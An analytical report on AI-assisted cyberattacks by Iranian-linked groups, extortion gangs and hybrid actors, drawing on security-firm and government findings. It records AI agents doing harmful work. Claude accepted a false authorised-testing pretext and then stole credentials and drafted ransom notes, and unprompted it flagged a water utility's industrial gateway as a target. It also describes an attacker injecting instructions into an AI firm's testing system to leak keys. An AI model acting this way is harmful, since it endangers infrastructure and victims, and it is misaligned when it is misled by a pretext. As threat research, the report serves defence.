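CyberAv3ngers has a hacktivist's name and posts political slogans, but it is a front persona that US agencies tie to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the country's armed forces. It became known in 2023 for vandalising the screens of water-system controllers. By late 2026 it was tampering with the programs that keep such equipment safe, and had apparently connected its own servers to AI models.

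### From slogans to safety controls

The group mostly attacks programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The group's campaign against PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics began in October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, according to *AI, the Iran-US Conflict, and the Threat to US Critical Infrastructure* by the security company CloudSEK. The next month, the group used a default password to get into American water systems. CloudSEK cites CISA's count of more than 75 compromised devices in the United States. The attackers put an ideological message on the screens, which took no more skill than the pro-Russian groups' intrusions through exposed remote access.

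In October 2024, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers. The users had researched default passwords for PLCs and drafted scripts for communicating with industrial equipment. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT gave them only limited, incremental help, which they could also have gotten from public tools without AI. This is plausible, since before the ban the group had broken into dozens of controllers with a password anyone could look up.

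The group's recent attacks are much more ambitious. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how the group went from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls in a campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the US and the UK. According to IntelFusions' summary of the research, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the attackers spent 18 months building up a changing fleet of rented servers and loading them with commercial engineering software. Between March and June 2026, they set up one of these servers to work with an additional kind of industrial system roughly every month. Once connected to a PLC, they could copy or rewrite its program and falsify the values that operators saw. They needed no custom malware because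 their traffic could pass for an engineer's.

A state unit with money, staff and nearly three years to practise would probably have improved without AI, so the change since 2023 doesn't show how much AI helped.

The security company Recorded Future has found evidence that the group now uses AI. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Recorded Future found a configuration for LiteLLM, a free program that gives users access to several AI models through one interface. The configuration was alongside chat applications set up for Persian speakers, on infrastructure that people linked to the group had probably used. Servers that help the group hide its traffic had also communicated with infrastructure that hosts Anthropic's Claude.

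Recorded Future says it has not confirmed any specific misuse. The operators may have asked for attack code or for help translating a manual. But if the company is right about who used the servers, the group has moved from individual chatbot accounts to a shared AI service for its staff. A service that connects to several models would also make a ban by any one developer less disruptive.

### Why equipment knowledge was scarce

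Industrial equipment varies far more than office networks, which mostly run the same few operating systems. Manufacturers use different programming software, and a PLC may store the level of a tank as a number that can't be interpreted without the plant's documents. To cause a particular kind of damage, an attacker must work out which number controls what, how the physical process will respond, and which alarms or mechanical safety devices will intervene. An attacker who guesses wrong may cause no damage and alert the staff.

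Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), for *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that attackers might once have had to obtain the equipment itself or study technical manuals. A state could do this more easily than a lone hacker, but even attackers interested in the same country's infrastructure differed widely in what they knew. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) describes malware aimed at Israeli desalination and water treatment plants as crude and unready for use. In the same quarter, other attackers caused a refrigeration unit at an Israeli food plant to fail and release its refrigerant, showing considerable understanding of how such systems work.

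AI can now supply much of this knowledge. Sean Tufts, an executive at the security company Claroty, said the company used about $6 worth of AI to recreate six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*). If the original research took one person about 1,000 working hours, the AI was more than 2,000 times as fast.

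An attacker may not gain that much. Claroty's staff already understood the equipment, so they knew what to ask and could recognise a correct answer. Repeating a known result is also easier than finding one for the first time. And research is only part of an attack. If CyberAv3ngers studied equipment during the 18 months it spent preparing servers, faster study might not have let it attack any sooner, though it could still have let the same number of people in the group learn about many more kinds of equipment.

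Other tests suggest that AI can also help attackers find targets and plan. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which CloudSEK had an AI agent repeat CyberAv3ngers' research on vulnerable American systems. The agent found an exposed system that was not in the original research, and CloudSEK estimated that an attacker would need less than five minutes to get a list of accessible devices with known default passwords.

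The security company Frenos gave 10 models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack, as Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model, which an attacker could run without any developer watching, succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, so the models might do better with more elaborate tools. But a plan that looks complete to an evaluator can still fail in a real plant, where the documents may be out of date and someone may have rewired a pump.

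### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who look for poorly protected controllers exposed to the internet, then use AI to turn public information about these devices into working tools. The tools can read and change a controller's memory and program, and the attackers disguise them as ordinary monitoring software.

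The agencies believe the attackers are probably studying targets and testing techniques to prepare for later disruption. They write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools, but give no figures.

They also don't name the attackers. Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that federal agencies had warned in July of Iran-affiliated hackers targeting PLCs from several manufacturers, including Siemens. Iran is an obvious suspect, but anyone can search the internet for exposed controllers. Without knowing who the attackers are, we can't tell how much the scripts added to what they could already do.

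### Water and refrigeration attacks in 2026

About two weeks before the Siemens warning, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 American states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian attackers targeting PLCs. In some towns the attackers affected water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the national supply. Mueller had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the American and British incidents.

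The most damaging of the 2026 attacks hit refrigeration. IntelFusions reports that on 11 and 12 October, attackers changed the defrost settings at more than 700 shops in France, causing fires, broken equipment and food losses in the tens of millions of euros. On 9 November, France attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC's cyber command. That attribution is another reason to doubt the pro-Russian groups' claims of responsibility. A broader wave of attacks followed across Europe in November. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* adds that the attackers targeted a blood service's cold storage, and that default passwords and internet-exposed systems made the attacks possible.

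CyberAv3ngers is probably part of the same unit, Shahid Kaveh. Recorded Future thinks the activity it tracks as CyberAv3ngers likely comes from part of the unit, and *Iran's Intelligence Group 13*, by DomainTools, profiles a sabotage cell within it that has targeted Unitronics controllers. According to Sabin, Recorded Future believes the group or an affiliate was likely behind two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems. But the company has not independently linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks or determined whether they involved AI.

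The table compares the evidence in the main cases of 2026, including an intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico.

| Attack | Link to Iran | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, January | None known; attacker unidentified | Investigators recovered AI-written attack tools |
| Israeli food plant, spring | An attacker using the name Cyber Isnaad Front, which Recorded Future treats as IRGC-backed | No direct evidence |
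| American water utilities, summer | Alleged | Not established |
| Siemens controllers, August | None officially stated; attackers unidentified | US agencies report AI-written scripts |
| French shops, October | Official French attribution to Shahid Kaveh | Not established |
| Refrigeration elsewhere in Europe, November | Recorded Future suspects CyberAv3ngers or an affiliate | Not established |

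Nobody has established that AI was used in the attacks with the best evidence that Iran was responsible, and no attacker has been identified in those with the best evidence of AI use. AI may well have helped in the refrigeration attacks. An Israeli incident responder told NPR that it appeared to be helping Iranian hackers quickly learn to manipulate such equipment, and Claroty's experiment shows that it could. But defrosting is an ordinary function of a refrigeration controller, so a patient person with a manual might have found the right setting without AI.

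### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI models to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and Monterrey's water and drainage utility, apparently in the same campaign in which a Claude user stole Mexican tax and voter data. Investigators could see much of what the AI did at the utility. The security company Dragos studied more than 350 files from that intrusion, most of them AI-written scripts. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude helped plan the intrusion and write and deploy the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models did analytical work.

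The attacker was looking for data to steal. While examining the utility's office network, Claude noticed a gateway to the industrial equipment and rated it a valuable target. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that nobody had prompted Claude about industrial systems. A Dragos analyst wrote on the company's blog that the attacker had "no prior objective" of targeting such systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. After Claude's assessment, the attacker told it to attack the gateway.

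Claude tried likely passwords, but the attempt failed because the utility had chosen strong ones. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything beyond the gateway.

AI thus supplied enough industrial knowledge to recognise an important target, but the attacker never got far enough to test whether it could also explain how to damage the water system. Models have improved a great deal since January 2026, so a newer one might find another way in, though it would still have to get past whatever protections the utility had behind the gateway.

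In terms of the expected-harm formula, the AI's suggestion added an attempt that would probably not have happened otherwise. It also changed the attacker's aim from stealing data to entering a system that controls a city's water. The suggestion therefore seems to have influenced the attacker's motive, which threat analysts usually treat as something the attacker brings to the AI. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, published by WaterISAC, an organisation through which water utilities share security information, notes that the attacker showed no expertise in industrial systems but was looking for a way into one within hours of entering the office network. If this happens often, utilities will have to worry about ordinary data thieves as well as hostile states.

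### War and AI

Another, simpler explanation for the increase in Iranian attacks is the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched coordinated airstrikes on Iran. Tufts thinks geopolitical developments are driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI is, because the attackers have "taken the gloves off". Many of the targets were vulnerable long before the war, and Iran may have held back from attacking them.

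In July, Recorded Future reached the compatible conclusion that AI had very likely sped up what Iranian attackers could already do, rather than creating new abilities, and that its clearest strategic benefit to Iran was in propaganda. In one campaign against human rights activists, outside researchers found extensive signs of AI-written code, but also signs that the attackers did not properly understand the technology. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future told Cybersecurity Dive that AI has not made Iran "a fundamentally different cyber power", but lets it act on its intentions faster.

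A shorter distance may matter most during a war, when commanders want results quickly and may want to attack equipment their staff have never seen. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sees a change in both the abilities of Iranian hackers and their willingness to use them. We can't use timing to separate the effects of the war from those of AI, because the war broke out while AI models were improving rapidly. Mueller has seen more probing of industrial equipment, but finds it difficult to tell how much of it is due to AI.

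The effects of war and AI may also multiply each other. As an invented example, suppose war triples the number of attacks and AI doubles the expected harm of each. Total harm then rises from 1 unit to 6. War alone would have added 2 units and AI alone 1, so the other 2 come from the combination. Tufts could then be right that war matters more, even though removing AI would halve the total.

If attacks on industrial equipment fell sharply during a lasting peace while AI kept improving, that would give some support to Tufts's view. Even then, the IRGC would keep any knowledge of refrigerators and water pumps that AI had helped it gather, and could use it in the next crisis.

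## ShinyHunters and other extortion criminals

Extortion criminals steal an organisation's data or lock its files and then demand money. They attack for profit, so a lasting peace would do little to stop them. Lower costs give them a reason to attack more often, and AI can lower costs by taking over much of the labour.

### Two cases from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The organisations included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred attack methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside victims' networks and helped decide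 which data to copy.

Claude also analyzed the stolen financial records to work out how much the extortionist should demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's finances. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude also drafted "profit plans" that listed other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals who appeared in it.

Anthropic concludes that one operator can now have the impact of a criminal team. That fits the amount of work involved, but the criminal knew enough to supply the methods, so AI may have replaced colleagues more than expertise. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim paid.

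In another case from the same report, AI seems to have replaced expertise. A seller based in Britain, whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004, had offered ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200 depending on the package. Without Claude, the seller apparently couldn't write the encryption or the features that hide the ransomware from security software. But buyers still had to break into a network and get a victim to pay. The seller would need more than 400 sales of the most expensive package to match a single $500,000 ransom.

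### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In 2026, Anthropic found several clusters of Claude users that it suspects are affiliates, and it tracks them together as GTG-50014. Each cluster had its own tools and ways of working, but their aims and methods were similar. The ShinyHunters name is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. In September, someone using the name reportedly hacked the website of a rival gang, Cl0p, and demanded money and a public apology. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers wondered whether other criminals had borrowed the name.

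Most of the affiliates' break-ins began with stolen credentials, such as passwords or access tokens (codes that let software log in). One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an automated search to collect codes that developers had left inside.

Software suppliers were especially valuable targets. One affiliate broke into a supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another intrusion, an attacker took roughly three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment, the rented computers and databases on which a company runs its services.

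The attackers also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, and stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. They posted the stolen data on a public website to pressure the provider to pay.

The operators often gave an agent a general goal, such as using a stolen credential or retrieving data from a set of targets. The agent examined the systems, wrote and ran programs, summarised the results and kept trying until it finished the task. According to Anthropic, the operator very often may not have understood the systems. People still chose targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

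These criminals probably put less thought into choosing targets than the hacktivist who attacked French parties did, because many of their victims were organisations whose credentials turned up in a search. Claude helped set the ransoms in the 2025 case, so decisions about money aren't entirely human either.

Attacking a supplier multiplies the number of victims with or without AI, so the 200 customer organisations are not good evidence of uplift on their own. Coveware, a company that helps victims of extortion, reports in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that Cl0p's 2023 attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit affected between 2,000 and 3,000 organisations. Cl0p did this before AI agents could run such attacks.

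AI more likely helped by speeding up the attacks and reducing the staff needed. The 34 hours and the three hours are better evidence of that, although Anthropic gives no times for similar attacks without AI.

### Why smaller targets become worth attacking

The profit from a series of attacks is roughly:

*profit = attempts × chance of payment × payment − cost of labour and tools*

The chance of payment depends on both whether the criminals break in and whether the victim then pays. Anthropic argues that AI lowers criminals' costs but leaves the possible payments largely unchanged, so they can profit from targets that were previously not worth the effort.

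As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs a gang $20,000 without AI and $2,000 with it, and 5% of attempts end in payment. A large company would pay $1 million and a small one $100,000.

| Target | Expected payment per attempt | Profit per attempt without AI | Profit per attempt with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $50,000 | $30,000 | $48,000 |
| Small company | $5,000 | −$15,000 | $3,000 |

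AI saves the gang $18,000 per attempt in both cases, but it changes the gang's decision only for the small company. It lowers the payment the gang needs to break even from $400,000 to $40,000.

Now suppose the gang has $200,000 to spend and knows of only 10 suitable large companies. Without AI, it attacks those 10 and expects a profit of $300,000. With AI, it can attack the same 10 and 90 small companies on the same budget, for an expected profit of $750,000. Its expected profit is 2.5 times as high, but it attacks 10 times as many organisations. Victims who refuse to pay must still repair their systems and deal with the theft, so harm can grow much faster than criminal income.

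AI could also raise the payments, for example by finding the most damaging documents in a large collection. Large companies would then become more attractive targets too, and the gang might have less reason to attack small ones.

### Reinvesting the proceeds

Criminals can use the money from one attack to fund the next. In 2021, Cl0p carried out its first mass data theft using a software flaw that reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware thinks the campaign probably earned tens of millions, which would buy many more such flaws.

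Criminals can also pay for help that AI can't provide. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the Silent Ransom Group, which extorts law firms, has sent people into offices, where they posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to let them use the computers.

A hacktivist who publishes a database usually gains attention but no income, so must fund the next attack through savings, donations or a sponsor. CARR, for example, allegedly relied on Russian military intelligence to pay for its DDoS services. This disadvantage shrinks as attacks become cheaper, because an activist with stolen AI access may need almost no budget. Criminals keep their advantage when an attack requires something expensive, such as an unpublished software flaw or a bribed employee.

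### The trade in stolen AI access

Attackers who steal a company's AI credentials can sell them, run attacks at the company's expense and make the activity look like the company's own. The hacktivist in France did the last two, and one ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Stolen access spares criminals the cost of AI, which would otherwise reduce their profit, and lets those whose accounts Anthropic has banned return under someone else's name.

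Some criminal groups now steal only AI access. They often sell it through brokers to resellers, who offer it to customers and replace keys that stop working. The customers can become victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers.

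Another Russian-speaking attacker, GTG-50020, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The attacker took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data, through extortion or a sale.

GTG-50020 then targeted AI companies. The attacker fed malicious instructions to one company's automated testing system, which revealed its credentials, including keys to several providers' models. The attack then switched automatically to the stolen keys. In a later campaign, GTG-50020 used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in four days.

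GTG-50020 was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from its customers and that the attacker never got into Anthropic's systems. It doesn't explain why GTG-50020 wanted the model. A stronger model might have helped with later attacks, and access to one would probably have sold for a high price. Either way, GTG-50020 put considerable effort into reaching a newer model even though it could already use released ones.

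### Ransomware and fraud totals

If AI has made extortion cheaper, we would expect more attacks, more newcomers and smaller victims, without a matching rise in revenue.

The first two have happened. Criminals listed 2,830 ransomware victims on their leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record, according to Pogorelec, citing the security company Check Point. Of the 117 groups that claimed a victim, 42 did so for the first time. The ten most active groups accounted for 49% of the victims, down from 71% in the first quarter.

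Ransom revenue has not kept up with the number of attacks. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransom payments for 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The 2024 total was $892 million, but criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third even if the 2025 total reaches $900 million. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, recorded its highest annual total, about $1.1 billion, in 2023.

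It is less clear that victims are getting smaller. The median victim in Coveware's cases had 200 employees in the last quarter of 2025 but 750 in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware sees only victims who seek its help, and small companies may be less likely to do so, so its figures neither support nor refute the prediction.

The increase in groups may also have causes other than AI. Police disrupted LockBit, once a leading ransomware gang, in 2024, and researchers suggest that criminals who left it may have formed new partnerships. Leak sites are an imperfect record because criminals decide what to post. One gang, DeadLock, listed most of its victims in a single batch in July, apparently from older attacks. None of these totals separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

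Ransom payments also understate the harm. The security company Sophos (2026) puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million.

Fraud takes far more money from its victims than ransomware does. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in reported losses from internet crime, up 26% in a year. Online fraud accounts for $17.7 billion, including most of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. Ransomware accounts for only $32 million, but that figure usually leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no amount. Even so, the ransom payments Chainalysis traced worldwide were only about a tenth of the investment-scam losses reported to the FBI.

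The FBI counted complaints involving AI for the first time in 2025. It received about 22,000, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of total reported losses. The FBI said this could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The loss figure also includes money the scammers would have stolen without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift.

AI could save more labour in fraud than in hacking. Cryptocurrency investment scams alone cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of them, using trafficked people as forced labour. The scammers spend much of their time winning victims' trust in online conversations, and a language model could hold thousands of these conversations at once.

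### Victims who refuse to pay

AI can help criminals write more frightening ransom notes, but victims can still refuse to pay. Chainalysis found that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Coveware reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of the cases it handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without payment. The median payment among those who paid was $400,000, so a few payments can still fund many failed extortion attempts.

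Sophos found a much higher payment rate, 48%, but it counted only victims whose data the attackers had encrypted. These victims may need the attackers' key to get back to work. Victims whose data was only copied would be paying for a promise to keep it secret, and just 15% of Coveware's clients in this group paid in the second quarter of 2026.

Victims have good reason to doubt such promises. After police disrupted LockBit, it emerged that the gang had kept data victims had paid it to delete. Paying also doesn't remove a company's legal duty to report a breach. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in Cl0p's 2021 campaign, but only about 2.5% in the MOVEit campaign two years later. It recorded no payments in Cl0p's next campaign, in 2024. An attacker who reaches 200 organisations through one supplier may therefore collect only a few ransoms, or none.

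Newcomers who rely on AI could make this worse for every extortionist. A promise to delete data is less believable from a new group, which has no reputation to protect. In the invented example, the small company stops being worth attacking if the chance of payment falls from 5% to below 2%. But if AI also cut the cost of an attempt from $2,000 to $200, a 0.2% chance would be enough. Coveware expects some gangs to return to encrypting files, which puts more pressure on victims because it can stop a business from operating.

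### Laundering and arrest

A criminal who receives a ransom in cryptocurrency must still hide where it came from before spending it. Laundering costs money, but it doesn't seem to hold many criminals back. Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 100 times the ransom payments it traced that year. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of this. Authorities do intercept some criminal money, including $700 million in cryptocurrency that a campaign against scam centres had restrained, according to the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*.

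Arrest is a more serious risk for the people involved. In April 2026, a joint operation by the FBI, Dubai police and China's Ministry of Public Security led to at least 276 arrests and shut at least nine scam centres, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). In September, Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old suspect linked to ShinyHunters, and authorities in Jordan reportedly detained another alleged member. Spanish and German police arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16, in an operation against the KillSec ransomware group.

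AI may even make arrest more likely for inexperienced criminals, because it can get them into important organisations without making them careful. The French-speaking operator who searched 1.8 million apps exposed the address of one of their own servers and several of their access codes. An AI model could explain how to avoid such mistakes, but the criminal would have to think to ask and then follow the advice every time.

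## Groups that mix politics, profit and state work

Some extortionists also claim a political cause, and some attackers earn money while working for a state. FunkSec and CyberVolk combined politics with ransomware. Greyvibe spied in Russia's interest and seems to have ties to cybercrime. North Korean IT workers took jobs at foreign companies under false identities and passed their earnings to the regime. All four count as hybrid attackers, but their resources and the amount of help they got from AI differed widely.

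### FunkSec

The ransomware group FunkSec opened a leak site in December 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that month, more than any other group. According to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), it aligned itself with the "Free Palestine" movement, targeted India and the United States, and had some members with a hacktivist past. It also sought money by demanding ransoms, some as low as $10,000, selling stolen data cheaply and offering its ransomware to other criminals.

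Its members seem to have had little skill. One asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data, and another posted screenshots that revealed a location in Algeria. AI apparently made up for some of this. The group's code contained detailed comments in perfect English, although its members otherwise wrote very basic English. The group also released new versions of its ransomware only days apart, and it circulated an AI-generated recording of a supposed call between Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu.

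The software was poor. The code in the sample Check Point examined was so repetitive that it called its folder-encryption routine five times. Zezula (2025) reports in *Decrypted* that samples "mostly fail to work". FunkSec had listed 113 victims by the time it went quiet in March 2025, and the security company Avast released a free decryptor that July. The Record's *Decryptor released for FunkSec ransomware* gives no reason for the group's disappearance.

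FunkSec probably claimed most of its December victims without encrypting anything. The earliest known source code for its AI-written ransomware appeared on 15 December, and the first known sample of the finished program on 31 December. Zezula assumes that the gang began by only stealing data. Check Point found that many of the leaks recycled data from earlier hacktivist campaigns. AI may have helped with other work, such as phishing, but the group put AI's share of its operations at only about 20%.

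### CyberVolk

CyberVolk promotes Russian interests, although researchers link it to India. SC Media, summarising research by the security company SentinelOne, reports that the group took its current name in May 2024 and was claiming ransomware victims by June. It built its ransomware from the code of another hacktivist group, AzzaSec, and typically demanded $1,000.

In August 2025, CyberVolk began selling new ransomware called VolkLocker. SentinelOne's *CyberVolk Returns* lists prices from $800 for one operating system to $2,200 for Windows and Linux. Customers managed their attacks through Telegram bots. But the program saved its master key in a plain-text file on the victim's computer and never deleted it. A victim who found the file could recover everything without paying.

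SentinelOne thinks the developers left a testing feature in the program by mistake and that the group struggled with quality control while recruiting less skilled customers. Rapid7 (2024) found that the group's earlier ransomware would accept a wrong key and appear to decrypt the files, but leave them unusable.

SentinelOne's analysis of VolkLocker mentions no sign of AI. CyberVolk and its customers already had borrowed code they might not have been able to write themselves, and Telegram bots that made it easy to run. This is some of what AI gives other novices, so AI would help them less. Still, a current AI model asked to review the code would probably find a key saved in plain text, so AI could have helped with quality control. Cyble's *Threat Actor Profile* dates the group's last observed activity to mid-December 2025, before today's models existed.

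### Greyvibe

Greyvibe has targeted Ukrainian soldiers, officials, businesses and civilians since at least August 2025. *GREYVIBE* (Hassan Nejad, 2026), a report for the security company WithSecure, concludes with high confidence that the group's activities serve Russian state interests, mainly by gathering intelligence. The group sent emails in the name of Ukrainian authorities and built fake websites for Ukrainian adult clubs. It also posed as women on Telegram and persuaded victims to visit the club sites, which infected their phones and computers with spyware.

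The group used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram throughout its attacks. AI helped it make pictures and websites, write malware, set up servers and prepare commands to run on victims' machines. Hassan Nejad rates the group's sophistication as low to moderate and thinks AI filled gaps in its skills and sped up its work. SecurityWeek reports that Google described what appears to be the same group asking language models "basic technical questions".

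The operators had some technical knowledge of their own. Comments in the code, apparently left by an AI agent, show that they had asked for particular methods. They still needed people to answer live video calls from victims on later versions of the club sites.

Greyvibe made mistakes that a more disciplined spy agency would probably have avoided. It uploaded hundreds of test files to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, and left a developer's username in some of its software. Flaws in LegionRelay, a program probably written with the help of AI, let WithSecure watch some of the group's activity for months.

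The group's source of money is unclear. WithSecure calls the group well resourced and found a cryptocurrency-mining program on a few victims' computers, but that would hardly pay for an operation of this size. The program is evidence of criminal ties, as is the fact that unrelated criminals used a version of one of the group's spying tools. Hassan Nejad has moderate confidence in those ties, but only low-to-moderate confidence that the group includes current or former criminals. Any such members might have joined a state unit, or they might take orders from one or work alongside state employees.

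AI may also have made it harder to tell how skilled Greyvibe's members already were. Researchers often link a new group to an old one through reused code, but Greyvibe could have had AI write new code to replace it. If its members had long worked under another name, AI added less to their skill than it appears.

### North Korean IT workers

North Korea's IT workers pose as foreigners to get remote jobs, often in software development. They work mainly to earn money for the state, although some also collect trade secrets and other sensitive data. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for weapons programmes.

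Such workers once trained for years at elite North Korean universities, which probably limited how many the regime could send. Anthropic argued in a 2025 report that AI removed this limit. The workers it observed seemed unable to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they passed interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with holding a job rather than looking for one.

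Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), by contrast, calls the workers "typically highly skilled". Both descriptions could be accurate. Skilled workers have less need to ask Claude basic questions, so Anthropic may have seen the least capable part of the workforce. The regime may also have started sending people it would once have rejected. In that case AI has given the state more workers, even if it has done little for the best-trained ones.

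AI also helps the workers deceive employers. Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) reports that suspected workers used ChatGPT to write cover letters, set up tools for faking video, and recruit Americans to house the laptops employers send. According to Fortune (2025), the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 infiltrated companies in a year, a rise of 220%, which implies about 100 the year before. CrowdStrike attributes most of the workers' success to automation, but some of the rise could reflect better detection or a larger workforce.

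AI suits this scheme better than extortion because employers pay for code, which AI can produce, while a ransomware victim may refuse to pay however good the gang's software is. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both banned accounts. A worker who cannot do the job without AI may lose the job soon after losing access. The workers seem to have found ways around the bans, since Microsoft was still reporting their use of AI in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *North Korean Threat Groups Using AI in Remote Technical Employee Schemes* (2026).

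### Why mixed motives might increase the gain

Hybrid groups may gain the most from AI because they can draw on money, recruits and protection, which AI can't easily supply. Crime can pay for political attacks, a cause can attract people who would not join an ordinary gang, and a state can protect attackers from arrest. A group with all three may lack only skill, which AI can provide.

Protection from arrest could greatly increase how much a group gains from AI. Suppose AI lets each of two groups carry out 10 more successful attacks a year. If police arrest one group after a year and the other works under a friendly government for five, AI adds 10 attacks in the first case and 50 in the second. The organisers of NoName057(16) have stayed in Russia, beyond the reach of European authorities, and Greyvibe's operators, who work Moscow hours, may be just as safe. Hassan Nejad notes that Russian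 intelligence services have used criminal groups before.

There is less evidence that these groups use criminal income to fund political attacks. Neither FunkSec nor CyberVolk is known to have spent ransom money this way, and their income was probably small. If CyberVolk had demanded $1,000 from each of 100 victims and 28% had paid, the share Chainalysis found for 2025, it would have earned $28,000. That would still buy a lot of AI use, so even a modest criminal income could support a campaign of political attacks if AI did most of the work.

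A hybrid group gains from combining motives only if the combination gives it something that neither motive would alone. CyberVolk's alliances show that a cause can bring in helpers and shared tools, but an ideological group can attract volunteers without seeking profit. Likewise, the state funding that pro-Russian collectives allegedly received did not require extortion.

### Why mixed motives might reduce it

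Political and criminal aims can conflict, because a hacktivist may benefit from exaggerating an attack, while an extortionist needs the victim to believe the threat. FunkSec's recycled leaks could bring it attention, but they also gave real victims a reason to doubt the group. Greyvibe's mining program may be another example, because mining slows a computer down and could lead a victim to discover the spyware. However, WithSecure cannot rule out that the group planted the mining program to look like criminals.

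Hybrids can also lose the trust of their partners, which AI can't restore. SC Media describes pro-Russian groups that extorted one another and threatened to report rivals to Telegram. Telegram banned CyberVolk in November 2024 and imposed further bans in 2025. This was a serious problem because the group handled its sales and support there, although AI can write a new sales bot in minutes.

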